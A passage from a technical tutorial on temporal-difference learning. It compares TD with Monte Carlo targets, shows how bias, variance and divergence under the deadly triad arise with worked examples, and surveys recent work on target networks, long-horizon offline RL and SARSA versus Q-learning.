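A learner could also build the fitted model and solve it. For $n$ states, this takes on the order of $n^2$ memory and $n^3$ computation. With 1,000 states, that is about a million numbers and a billion operations. TD(0) approaches the same answer by storing $n$ numbers and making repeated passes over the data.

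### When the next state is better evidence than the result

Sutton illustrated the same point with a board game in which an unfamiliar position leads to a known bad one, from which the player wins only 10% of the time. The supervised label for the unfamiliar position is 1 or 0, depending on the result of the game, whereas the TD(0) target is about 0.1 whatever the result. Sutton concluded that the bad position's estimate is the better target, because luck in the remaining moves doesn't affect it.

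The argument assumes that the estimate for the bad position is about right. Sutton acknowledged that such estimates will always contain errors, and that an example like this cannot show whether temporal-difference learning does better on balance.

He also described a case in which TD learning can do worse. Suppose the bad position usually leads to defeat, but always leads to victory when the unfamiliar position came before it. The true value of the unfamiliar position is then 1. The supervised learner gets this right from the first game, because every label is 1. TD(0) instead keeps moving its estimate towards the bad position's average result. If the bad position leads to a win 10% of the time, a table-based TD(0) learner will settle near 0.1 for the unfamiliar position, however many games it plays.

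TD(0) fails here because the state omits information that affects future reward. Two games can reach the same board position with different chances of winning, but the learner has only one estimate for both. Such states lack the Markov property, which requires that the future depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones. We cannot tell from the eight episodes whether B has this property. If the reward from B is always 0 after A, then the Monte Carlo estimate of 0 for A is correct.

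One remedy is to include earlier observations in the state description, so that the bad position counts as two states depending on what preceded it. Targets that span more steps also help, because they include more of what actually happened after the misleading state. Sutton thought the order of states would help more often than it misled, but he called the problem a greater difficulty for temporal-difference methods than for supervised ones.

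### The 1988 random walk

Sutton used a random walk to test whether temporal-difference methods learn more from the same data. The walk has five states in a row, labelled B to F. It starts in the middle state, D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it steps off one end. The outcome is 0 if it ends on the left and 1 if it ends on the right. The value of a state is therefore the probability of ending on the right, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 for B to F respectively.

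He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and ran TD(λ) on all of them with λ at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. At λ = 1, TD(λ) is the Widrow-Hoff rule, a supervised learning method. He measured the root mean squared difference between the learned predictions and the true probabilities, averaged over the training sets.

In the first experiment, each learner went through its ten walks repeatedly until its weights stopped changing. The error was largest at λ = 1, fell rapidly as λ decreased, and was smallest at λ = 0. Sutton was measuring accuracy on the process that produced the walks, whereas the Widrow-Hoff rule under repeated presentation minimises squared error on the outcomes of the ten training walks. On average, only six walks in ten reach state B, so the supervised estimate for B uses about six outcomes. TD(0) also learns about B from walks that never reach it, because they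 improve its estimate for the neighbouring state C.

In the second experiment, each learner went through its ten walks only once, updating after each walk, with all predictions starting at 0.5. Sutton tried a range of step sizes and compared the methods using the best step size for each. Supervised learning was again the worst, and the best λ was now about 0.3. TD(0) did less well because it passes information back by only one state per walk, as in the three-state chain, and ten walks are too few for that. All the methods with λ below 1 also beat the supervised rule over a wider range of step sizes.

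Sutton and Barto repeated the comparison with up to 100 walks, averaging over 100 runs. TD(0) had consistently lower error than the Monte Carlo method, both when the learner updated as it went and when it trained to convergence on all the walks so far.

These results are clear, but the task suits TD(0) unusually well. The states have the Markov property, the learner has a separate estimate for each state, and the outcomes are very noisy. The Monte Carlo method was faster in the three-state chain, where the outcomes had no noise.

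### Bias and variance

A target's bias is the difference between its average and the true value, and its variance measures how much it scatters around that average. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

The Monte Carlo target has no bias. For TD(0), subtracting the Bellman equation from the average target leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,] - v_\pi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\,V(S_{t+1}) - v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

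The bias of the target is the average error in the next estimate, multiplied by the discount factor. In the random walk, suppose all estimates are still 0.5. From F, the next step is equally likely to end the walk on the right, with a reward of 1, or to lead back to E. The average target is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which is below F's true value of 0.833.

In return, the target scatters less. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, give a short proof for tasks that end in success or failure. Let $Z$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $p_t$ be the true probability of success given everything observed up to step $t$. The law of total variance gives

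$$\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid \text{history to } t) = \mathrm{Var}(p_{t+1} \mid \text{history to } t) + \mathbb{E}[\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid \text{history to } t{+}1) \mid \text{history to } t\,]$$

The left side is the variance of the Monte Carlo target. The first term on the right is the variance of a bootstrapped target whose next prediction is exactly correct. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the next step, and it can't be negative. Bootstrapping removes that uncertainty from the target.

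In the random walk, the Monte Carlo target for D is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. The ideal bootstrapped target is 1/3 or 2/3, and its variance is 1/36, one ninth as large. In Sutton's board game, the unfamiliar position always leads to the bad one, so the ideal target is always 0.1 and has no variance.

The proof applies when the next predictions are correct, and at the start they usually aren't. TD(0)'s early targets are therefore steadier but wrong on average. If the predictions are stored in a table and the states are Markov, this bias disappears as the estimates improve. In the meantime, the choice of $n$ in $n$-step targets, or of λ, controls how much bias the targets have.

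With shared parameters, some bias can remain forever. Sutton and Barto extend the random walk to 1,000 states, with jumps of up to 100 states in either direction, and give the learner one estimate for each block of 100 states. After 100,000 episodes, the Monte Carlo method came close to the best predictions that ten estimates allow. TD(0) settled on estimates that were further from the true values. The better method can therefore depend on how long learning continues, since TD(0) may be more accurate early on and less accurate at the end.

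### When bootstrapping saves data

Suppose A always leads to B without a reward, and each visit to B independently ends in success with probability $p$. If the data contain $n_A$ visits to A and $n_B$ visits to B, the Monte Carlo estimate for A averages $n_A$ outcomes, so its variance is $p(1-p)/n_A$. The batch TD(0) estimate for A equals the estimate for B, which averages $n_B$ outcomes, so its variance is $p(1-p)/n_B$.

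In the eight episodes, $n_A$ is 1 and $n_B$ is 8, so the variance for A is eight times smaller under TD(0). But if every visit to B came through A, the two counts would be equal, and so would the two estimates. Bootstrapping reduces the data needed when paths from different states merge, because the learner can then pool all the outcomes observed after the merging point.

In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo show that, for Markov chains with finitely many states and given a large amount of data, the degree of pooling determines the percentage reduction in mean squared error. The reduction ranges from zero to very large, depending on the problem.

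They find that the benefit can be especially large when estimating the difference between two states' values, which is all an agent needs to choose between them. Suppose two states both lead to B, with rewards of 2 and 1. TD(0) estimates the difference between them as exactly 1, because both estimates include the same estimate for B, which cancels. The Monte Carlo estimates come from separate sets of episodes, so random variation in both sets affects their difference.

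In an exercise in Sutton and Barto, a commuter with long experience of the drive home moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. Temporal-difference learning can use the old estimates from the highway onwards and only has to learn the new first stretch. The Monte Carlo method has to learn the total time from complete drives from the new office, each of which is affected by variation in highway traffic.

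These results don't prove that temporal-difference learning is faster in general. In 2018 Sutton and Barto wrote that nobody had proved that either method converges faster, and that it wasn't clear how best to pose the question, though in practice temporal-difference methods had usually been faster on tasks with randomness. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, still list the efficiency of bootstrapping as unresolved. Their methods give upper bounds on the error after a finite number of updates, as explicit functions of $n$ or λ. An upper bound limits how large the error can be, but comparing two methods also requires a matching lower bound. The result on pooling doesn't conflict with this, because it describes estimates from a large batch of data, not the speed of a learner that updates as it goes.

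### A comparison on robot tasks

The robot study by Wu and colleagues compares the two kinds of target in a much larger system. They trained a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input, to predict from recent camera images whether a robot arm would complete its task. The training data were 1,600 attempts by an existing robot policy, 890 of them successful. The comparison used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. In the Monte Carlo version, they labelled every moment of an attempt with its final outcome. In the temporal-difference version, they used the outcome as the target only at the end of the attempt. At every earlier moment, the target was the prediction for one step later, computed by a slowly updated copy of the model.

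| Average over four groups of tasks | Temporal-difference | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise during expert demonstrations (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Predictions fall when the demonstration runs backwards (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Squared error of the final prediction (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ranking of successes above failures (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 |

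The temporal-difference version was far better on the first two measures and slightly better at ranking, but the Monte Carlo version had a smaller error on the final prediction. In one successful attempt shown in the study, the Monte Carlo predictions were high from the beginning, while the temporal-difference predictions stayed lower until the robot had grasped the object and put it in place.

Wu and colleagues take this as support for their variance argument, but the measures test it only indirectly. The argument is about how accurate predictions are in the middle of an attempt. The first two measures check whether predictions rise and fall in the expected order, which they could do even if the probabilities were badly wrong. The squared error does measure accuracy, but only at the last moment, when little is left to predict. A direct test would take all the moments when the model predicted,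 say, a 70% chance of success, and check whether about 70% of those attempts succeeded.

The study's mathematical result assumes that each prediction uses everything observed so far, but the model receives only a short window of recent images. On one group of tasks, lengthening the window from one image to five substantially improved the ordering and ranking scores. Windows longer than five images made most of the scores worse, perhaps because early progress kept the model's predictions high after an attempt had started to go wrong.

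### Is it supervised learning with moving labels?

One could say that temporal-difference learning is just supervised learning with labels that change. This is almost literally true of a procedure called fitted value iteration. The learner freezes its current predictor, uses it to compute a target for every transition in the data, and fits a new predictor to those targets by ordinary regression. It then repeats the process with the new predictor. Bista's textbook introduces the procedure together with what it calls the supervised-learning view of reinforcement learning.

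On the eight episodes, with all estimates starting at 0, the target for A in the first round is 0 and the targets for B are the rewards themselves. The regression gives $V(A) = 0$ and $V(B) = 0.75$, which is the Monte Carlo answer. In the second round, the target for A is 0.75, so $V(A)$ becomes 0.75, and neither estimate changes after that.

Each round is supervised learning with fixed labels and a fixed loss, so the learner can use any standard regression method. Wu and colleagues analyze a sequence of rounds that starts from the known outcome at the last step and moves backward, fitting the predictions for each step to the predictions for the step after it. They prove that every prediction equals the true probability of success in the ideal case, where each regression has unlimited data and can represent any function of the history.

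But this view leaves out how each round's predictions determine the next round's labels. The goal in supervised learning is to fit the labels well, yet the first round of fitted value iteration fitted its labels as well as possible and still gave A a different value from the one the procedure ends with. Whether the predictions settle, and on what values, depends on this link between rounds, which the theory of a single regression doesn't cover. TD(0) differs even more from supervised learning, because it takes only a small step towards each target before the targets change again. Sutton noted that for λ below 1, TD(λ) makes weight changes that differ from those of any supervised method.

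Chen and Maguluri describe the relationship in a more useful way. They study procedures that repeatedly move an estimate part of the way towards a target computed from it:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,T(\theta, D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current estimate, $D$ is a random sample of data, and $T$ computes a target from both. The aim is to find a fixed point, an estimate that equals its own average target. Gradient descent on a well-behaved loss has this form, and so does TD(0). If the average target is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together, there is exactly one fixed point. With a suitably small constant step size, the expected squared error then shrinks geometrically to a level proportional to the step size. For gradient descent, the contraction comes from the shape of the loss. For linear TD(0) there is no loss to provide it, so it has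 to come from the transitions, the features and the proportions in which the learner updates the states. (In reinforcement learning, those proportions usually depend on the agent's own behaviour.)

The supervised view can also mislead when checking the result. A supervised learner's error on new labelled examples directly estimates how well it predicts. If the labels are bootstrapped targets, the same calculation on new transitions mostly compares the learner's predictions with each other. Measuring the value error requires returns that the agent actually received, or true values from another source.

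## When consistent predictions are wrong

Suppose state A always leads to B, B always leads back to A, and neither step brings a reward. The true value of both states is 0. If γ is 1 and a learner values both states at 10, the predictions agree and the TD error in each state is $0 + 10 - 10 = 0$, so TD(0) never corrects them, however long the learner stays in the loop. Any other shared value would be equally stable.

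Discounting removes the ambiguity. When γ is below 1, both TD errors are zero only if $V(A) = \gamma V(B)$ and $V(B) = \gamma V(A)$. Together these give $V(A) = \gamma^2 V(A)$, so both values must be 0. But the correction can be weak. If γ is 0.99 and both estimates are 10, each estimate is wrong by 10, but the TD error is only $9.9 - 10 = -0.1$. With a step size of 0.1, the learner needs about 700 updates to each state to bring the estimates down to 5.

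### How much error a small TD error can hide

Let $\Delta(s)$ be the value error in state $s$, meaning the estimate $V(s)$ minus the true value $v_\pi(s)$. Subtracting the Bellman equation from the definition of the TD error gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\delta_t \mid S_t = s\,] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\,\Delta(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,] - \Delta(s)$$

The expected TD error is therefore a difference between value errors, and errors in the same direction largely cancel. If the expected TD error is never larger than $e$ in size, the largest value error $M$ can't exceed $e + \gamma M$, so

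$$M \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e$ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 10, which is exactly the error in the loop.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that in every environment, some set of estimates reaches this limit. It also proves that the largest value error is at least $e/(1+\gamma)$, where $e$ is the largest expected TD error. Both limits also hold when the errors are averaged over the states the policy visits. If the expected TD error averages 1 in size and γ is 0.99, the average value error could be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

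They illustrate the cancellation with two predictors. One adds 1 to every true value, and the other adds either 1 or −1 at random. Both are wrong by 1 everywhere, but the average size of the expected TD error is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The constant offset would not harm an agent that only compares actions, because it raises every action's value equally, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how much reward to expect.

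When γ is below 1, an expected TD error of exactly zero guarantees correct values only if it is zero in every state the policy can reach. Recorded data often omit some of those states. Suppose γ is 0.99, all rewards are zero, and the data contain a single transition, from one state to another. If a learner values the first state at 10 and the second at 10/0.99, or about 10.1, the TD error on that transition is zero, even though both true values are zero. Infinitely many other pairs of values fit equally well, and the learner can't distinguish between them by going over the same data again.

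Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem with neural networks on standard benchmarks. They trained predictors on a million transitions produced by the policy they were evaluating. They compared three methods: minimising the squared TD error directly, repeatedly fitting the network to targets from a frozen copy, and using Monte Carlo returns. Direct minimisation produced the lowest TD errors and the Monte Carlo method the highest, but direct minimisation had higher value errors than training with frozen targets. When the data came from a different policy, direct minimisation brought the TD error close to zero but left large value errors, even for the situations and actions in the data.

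### Two states valued w and 2w

In these examples the estimates are wrong but stable. When states share parameters, the estimates can also grow without limit. Sutton and Barto show this with two states and a single weight $w$. The value estimate is $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, and the first always leads to the second with no reward. If all rewards are zero, the correct weight is 0.

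Suppose $w$ starts at 10, γ is 0.99 and the step size is 0.1. The first state's estimate is 10 and its target is $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$, so the TD error is 9.8 and $w$ rises to 10.98. This also raises the second state's estimate, to 21.96. At the next update the TD error is about 10.8, larger than before. In general,

$$w \leftarrow [\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]\,w$$

The term in brackets is greater than 1 whenever γ exceeds 0.5. Here it is 1.098, so after 50 updates $w$ is above 1,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

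This example depends on the learner updating only on the first transition. Suppose the second state ends the episode with no reward, and the learner updates on that step too. The TD error there is $-2w$. The second state's estimate changes by 2 for each unit of $w$, so the update subtracts $4\alpha w$. This is more than the $\alpha(2\gamma-1)w$ added by the first transition, so $w$ shrinks towards 0.

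A learner can miss the second update in off-policy learning, where it learns the value of one policy from data produced by another. After reaching the second state, the agent collecting the data may take an action that the policy being evaluated never takes. The outcome of that action is not evidence about the policy being evaluated, so the learner gives it a weight of zero.

Updating both states isn't always enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a case in which the first state leads to the second, the second leads only to itself, and all rewards are zero. The estimated values of the two states are $w$ and $2w$. With γ at 0.99, an update to the first state adds $0.98\alpha w$ to $w$, and an update to the second subtracts only $0.04\alpha w$. So $w$ grows if the learner updates both equally often, and shrinks only if more than about 96% of the updates go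 to the second state. An agent that follows the policy easily exceeds that share, since it leaves the first state once and never returns.

### The deadly triad

This divergence comes from combining bootstrapping, function approximation (computing values from shared parameters) and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. In the example with $w$ and $2w$, removing any one of the three prevents the growth. If each state had its own table entry, raising the first estimate wouldn't change its target. If the learner trained on observed returns, every target would be 0. If the data came from the policy itself, the learner would also update the second state as often as the policy visits it.

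The best-known full example is Leemon Baird's, from 1995. Sutton and Barto's version has seven states and eight weights. The estimated value of state $i$ is $2w_i + w_8$ for the first six states and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for the seventh. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.99. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state. The data come from a policy that moves there one time in seven and otherwise picks one of the other six at random, so the learner updates all seven states equally often.

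The weights grow without limit at any positive step size, although setting them all to zero would give the correct values. The shared weight $w_8$ behaves like $w$ in the smaller example, since it counts once in six of the estimates and twice in the estimate they all move towards. The estimates converge if the learner changes only the proportions of its updates, to match how often the evaluated policy visits each state. Neither limited capacity nor noise causes the divergence. The feature vectors are linearly independent, as Sutton's 1988 theorem required, and the weights also diverge when the learner averages over all possible next states instead of sampling them.

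This agrees with Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's guarantee for linear predictors trained on the policy's own data. A short calculation shows why the proportions matter. Take a process that has settled into a steady pattern, with all rewards zero, and let $v$ and $v'$ be the current and next predictions. The average update shrinks the weights if $\mathbb{E}[\gamma v v' - v^2]$ is negative. The product $vv'$ is never more than the average of $v^2$ and $v'^2$. On the policy's own data, $v^2$ and $v'^2$ have the same average, because every next state becomes the current state one step later. Therefore

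$$\mathbb{E}[\,\gamma v v' - v^2\,] \le -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\,v^2\,]$$

and the average update always shrinks weights that predict anything other than zero. (Rewards change where the weights settle, but not whether they settle.) In the example with $w$ and $2w$, off-policy data break the argument. If the learner updates only the first transition, $v'$ is always twice $v$, and the left side is $(2\gamma - 1)w^2$, which is positive when γ is above 0.5.

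*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses this difference to explain why Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded while Baird's example diverged. TD-Gammon combined bootstrapping with a neural network, but it learned from games played by the same policy it was evaluating. The survey adds that any two parts of the triad are safe together. This claim is slightly too strong, because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear predictor that diverges on the policy's own data, though Sutton and Barto describe such cases as contrived.

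Giving up any part of the triad has a drawback. Large problems need function approximation, and bootstrapping often saves a great deal of data and memory. Off-policy learning lets an agent reuse old experience and learn about many policies from a single stream of data.

Baird proposed keeping all three and changing the update instead. His residual-gradient method follows the full gradient of the squared TD error, so it converges, but generally to different values from TD(0). This direct minimisation did poorly in the experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, so guaranteed convergence doesn't ensure accurate predictions.

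### Freezing the target

The most widely used remedy in deep reinforcement learning is the target network, the older copy that computes the targets. It became standard with DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari video games. DQN estimates the values of actions, and its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. It also stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them, which is called experience replay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DQN contains the whole deadly triad, and that replay and target networks made it stable enough in practice without removing the danger.

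DQN copies its current parameters into the target network after a fixed number of steps. Many later systems instead move the target network a small fraction of the way towards the current parameters, such as 0.5%, at every step. Both methods give the learner a more stationary objective, as *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) analyses periodic copying as a series of rounds, much like the fitted value iteration described earlier.

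Learning can still diverge with a periodically copied target network. In the example with $w$ and $2w$, if we freeze the target at $w = 10$ and keep updating on the first transition, the weight rises to 19.8 and stops. After the next copy, it rises to 39.2. The weight now grows in steps instead of continuously, but it still nearly doubles with each copy.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that fitting both states perfectly well may not help either. In their example, the second state returns to itself with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise ends the episode. If the learner weights the two states equally and finds the best possible fit in each round, then

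$$w_{k+1} = \frac{6 - 4\varepsilon}{5}\,\gamma\, w_k$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, each round multiplies $w$ by about 1.11. Under the policy, an episode visits the second state ten times on average for each visit to the first. Weighting the fit in that proportion changes the multiplier to about 0.92, so the estimates converge to zero.

Target networks guarantee convergence under further conditions. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves this for linear Q-learning, which is DQN's method with a linear predictor. With a constant step size, the method converges to the exact solution that its features allow if the target changes slowly enough and the matrices that describe the updates satisfy certain conditions. Earlier work covered other cases, such as linear predictors with more parameters than they need. These results don't cover every network and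 dataset on which people use target networks.

A target network is not always necessary. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) reports a preliminary test on a simulated walking robot. Removing the target network and adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, sped up early learning and left final performance about the same.

### A thousand small errors

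A learner can avoid divergence and still accumulate error over many steps. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. They argued that one-step targets work badly when the goal is many steps away, because each target inherits the errors of all the targets after it.

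The first test used a task called combination-lock, which has a long row of states and two actions. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, with no discounting, so the true value of a state under the best policy is minus the number of steps left. The number of states, $H$, ranged from 256 to 4,096. The order of the states and the correct actions were random but fixed, so the network had to memorise them.

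Without discounting, the bound $e/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite, and the error depends on how many times the learner bootstraps before the episode ends. Suppose every one-step target is too low by 0.01. The estimate 4,096 steps from the end will then be too low by about 41. A learner with 64-step targets bootstraps only 64 times over the same distance, so the same error per target would add up to 0.64.

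Park and colleagues trained a one-step and a 64-step version of DQN for five million gradient steps each. The one-step learner's success rate fell faster as the row got longer. The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner had much larger value errors. The value errors grew with distance from the goal, as they would if each target passed on the errors of later ones. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks made little or no difference.

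Each learner trained on data that covered its own kind of target evenly, which made the comparison fairer, since the one-step learner did worse on the other dataset. But half of the 64-step segments consisted entirely of correct actions, which favoured the 64-step learner because this is the best case for a long target. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might solve the task with one-step targets, but their experiments show that such a solution would be hard to find and would require a lot of computation.

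The researchers then tested agents on four difficult tasks for simulated robots. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into place. In two others, the arm solves a puzzle by pressing buttons on a grid, and in the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The datasets contained up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size. To rule out other causes of failure, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that were too unlike the data.

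None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and every method failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data increased. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them, and sometimes made performance worse. Training the largest network took eight days.

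Next, Park and colleagues changed one of the standard methods to use targets of 25 or 50 steps, keeping the same network size and training objective. They also tested methods that split the task between one part of the agent that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it. The table gives success rates with a billion transitions after one million training steps, a fifth of the full training run. The last column shows SHARSA, a method they introduced, which combines long targets with intermediate goals.

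| Task | One-step targets | 25- or 50-step targets | Intermediate goals, imitation only | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Puzzle, 4 by 5 | 19% | 20% | 4% | 93% |
| Puzzle, 4 by 6 | 11% | 7% | 2% | 56% |
| Humanoid maze | 5% | 82% | 19% | 48% |

Longer targets made a large difference in the maze. They had little effect on the other tasks by this point in training, although Park and colleagues report substantial gains on many tasks over the full run. On the cubes, a method that imitated the data using intermediate goals, and learned no values, did as well as SHARSA, so accumulated value error can't be the whole explanation there. Park and colleagues also point out that choosing actions for a distant goal is difficult in itself. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, and no method mastered them all.

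The combination-lock experiment is the stronger evidence about value errors because the true values were known. The robot experiments show that the difficulty persists with large networks and a lot of data, and that shortening the chain of predictions can help.

### Fewer bootstrapped steps

Targets of $n$ steps add randomness, and in off-policy learning they are also biased towards the behaviour in the data, as *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) explains. Suppose a recorded robot wandered for 20 steps before picking up a cube that it could have reached in 5. A 20-step target counts the whole detour, even if the learner has already found the direct route from other recordings. Reweighting the recorded actions can correct the bias in principle, but it often makes the targets much noisier.

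Action chunking avoids much of this bias by changing what the learner predicts. The critic, the part of an agent that predicts value, estimates the value of a sequence of $h$ actions instead of a single action. The $h$ recorded rewards then belong to exactly the sequence under evaluation, and the bootstrapped part of the target begins after the sequence ends. Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, note that accumulated error then scales with

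$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^h} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99 and chunks of ten actions, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5.

The drawback is that the critic evaluates sequences that the agent carries out without reacting to what happens along the way. If an object slips out of a robot's hand at the second step, the remaining actions in the chunk may be useless. The best fixed sequence is therefore generally worth no more than the best policy that can react, and often less. The recorded rewards can also bias the critic's estimate if the person or program that produced the data reacted to events during the chunk. Li and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased if the recorded actions don't depend on the states within the chunk, and they bound the error when this is only approximately true.

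Both groups try to keep the long targets without giving up the ability to react. Li and colleagues use a critic for long chunks to train an agent that chooses only the first few actions. A second critic estimates how good those actions would be if the best available continuation followed. Their method outperformed all the methods they compared it with on the six hardest environments in OGBench, the collection of simulated robot tasks that Park and colleagues drew on.

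Song and colleagues train one critic with single-step targets and another with chunks, and add a penalty that pulls the first towards the second. In a small grid world with artificial noise in the targets, the single-step critic had large errors far from the goal. The chunked critic learned quickly but remained wrong in some intermediate states. The combined method had lower errors than either. Song and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen penalty strength, the upper limit on its error is always lower than the chunked critic's. Further conditions are needed for it to be lower than the single-step critic's.

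### Divide and conquer

A fixed $n$ or $h$ shortens the chain only by a constant factor. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, describe a way to shorten it much more when the task is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. If nothing is random and the agent receives a single reward of 1 on arrival, the best value of a state $s$ for a goal $g$ is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps on the shortest route. A route through an intermediate state $m$ can't be shorter than the shortest route, so

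$$V(s,g) \ge V(s,m)\,V(m,g)$$

with equality when $m$ lies on a shortest route. The learner can therefore estimate the value of a long route by multiplying the values of its two halves. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of doubling, compared with 1,024 one-step updates or 16 updates with 64-step targets.

Trying every possible intermediate state $m$ and taking the largest product would favour whichever estimates happened to be too high. Transitive RL limits this bias by using only intermediate states from the same recorded run, and by replacing the maximum with a regression that leans towards higher values. It also gives more weight to short routes, since the estimates for long ones depend on them. Of the methods tested, it performed best on difficult robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps.

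A small number of rounds doesn't guarantee a small total error. When the learner joins two halves, their errors in distance add up. If every join also added one-tenth of a step, the estimate for a 1,024-step route, which takes 1,023 joins, would be about 102 steps too long. One-step updates with the same error would do equally badly. The advantage of joining halves has to come from smaller errors at each join, or from long estimates relying less on unfinished short ones.

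Jeon and Lee (2026) address the second possibility in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. They split each recorded route in half repeatedly until only single steps remain, then train on the pieces from shortest to longest. In a controlled experiment, errors grew much more slowly with distance than under standard updates. This procedure only learns the lengths of recorded routes, so they add ordinary multi-step bootstrapping to find shorter routes that combine parts of different recordings. On the five hardest OGBench tasks, their method averaged 64, compared with 55 for the best earlier method, and removing either part made it worse.

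The multiplication rule also fails when outcomes are random. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, give the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. From the first, the goal is one step away, and from the second it is ten. The true value at the teleporter, with γ at 0.99, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{11} \approx 0.938$$

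Transitive RL treats every recorded transition as one the agent can choose to make. It therefore picks the lucky route, with a value of $\gamma^2 \approx 0.980$, which corresponds to a distance of 2 steps. The true value corresponds to about 6.4 steps. More data won't correct the estimate, because the lucky transition does occur in the data.

They solve this by bringing back the one-step TD target. This target averages over the places the teleporter might send the agent in a single step, which the multiplication rule fails to do. It is also available for states and goals that never appear in the same recording, where Transitive RL has no target. Multiplication still carries information over long distances. Across 19 OGBench tasks, some random and some not, the combination had the highest average success rate of the methods compared.

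### What an imperfect target can teach

An inaccurate target can still improve a prediction. In the three-state chain from A to B to C, B's target in the second episode was 0.5, half the true value, but it moved B's estimate in the right direction. The harder case is a neural network that starts learning from later predictions long before they are accurate.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* that temporal-difference learning can work in a family of tasks they constructed. Each task has $H$ stages, and at each stage the learner observes $d$ numbers. The learner collects a batch of random experience, takes one gradient step and immediately copies the result into its target network, so it never finishes fitting one set of targets before they change. But once it has learned part of the pattern that predicts reward at a later stage,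 its estimates for that stage help it learn useful features for an earlier stage that has no reward of its own. The estimates for both stages then improve together. The number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to $H$ times $d$.

The tasks avoid some of the difficulties described above because each stage has its own network, so correcting a prediction can't move its own target, unlike in the example with $w$ and $2w$. The guarantee also allows for errors from limited data and network size, and for predictions that are shifted by the same amount for every action. Such a shift doesn't change which action is ranked best, but the predicted reward may still be wrong.

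## How predictions of reward come to choose actions

In most of the examples so far, a learner predicted the results of a fixed policy. An agent can also use its predictions to choose actions. It estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. State values are enough for this only if the agent knows where each action leads. Many control methods therefore learn a value for each action in each state, written $Q(s,a)$.

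### SARSA, Q-learning and actor-critic methods

SARSA applies the TD(0) rule to pairs of states and actions. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the target

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1})$$

SARSA is named after the five things its update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Since the target contains the value of the action the agent actually takes next, SARSA predicts the return of the agent's current policy, including any random actions it takes to explore.

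Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes the same kind of update but uses the highest estimate in the next state, so its target is

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$$

Q-learning predicts the return the agent would get by taking the best action at every later step, even if the agent acts differently in practice. Suppose the next state offers two actions with estimates of 10 and 2, and the agent explores by taking the worse one. With no reward for reaching that state and no discounting, the SARSA target is 2 and the Q-learning target is 10.

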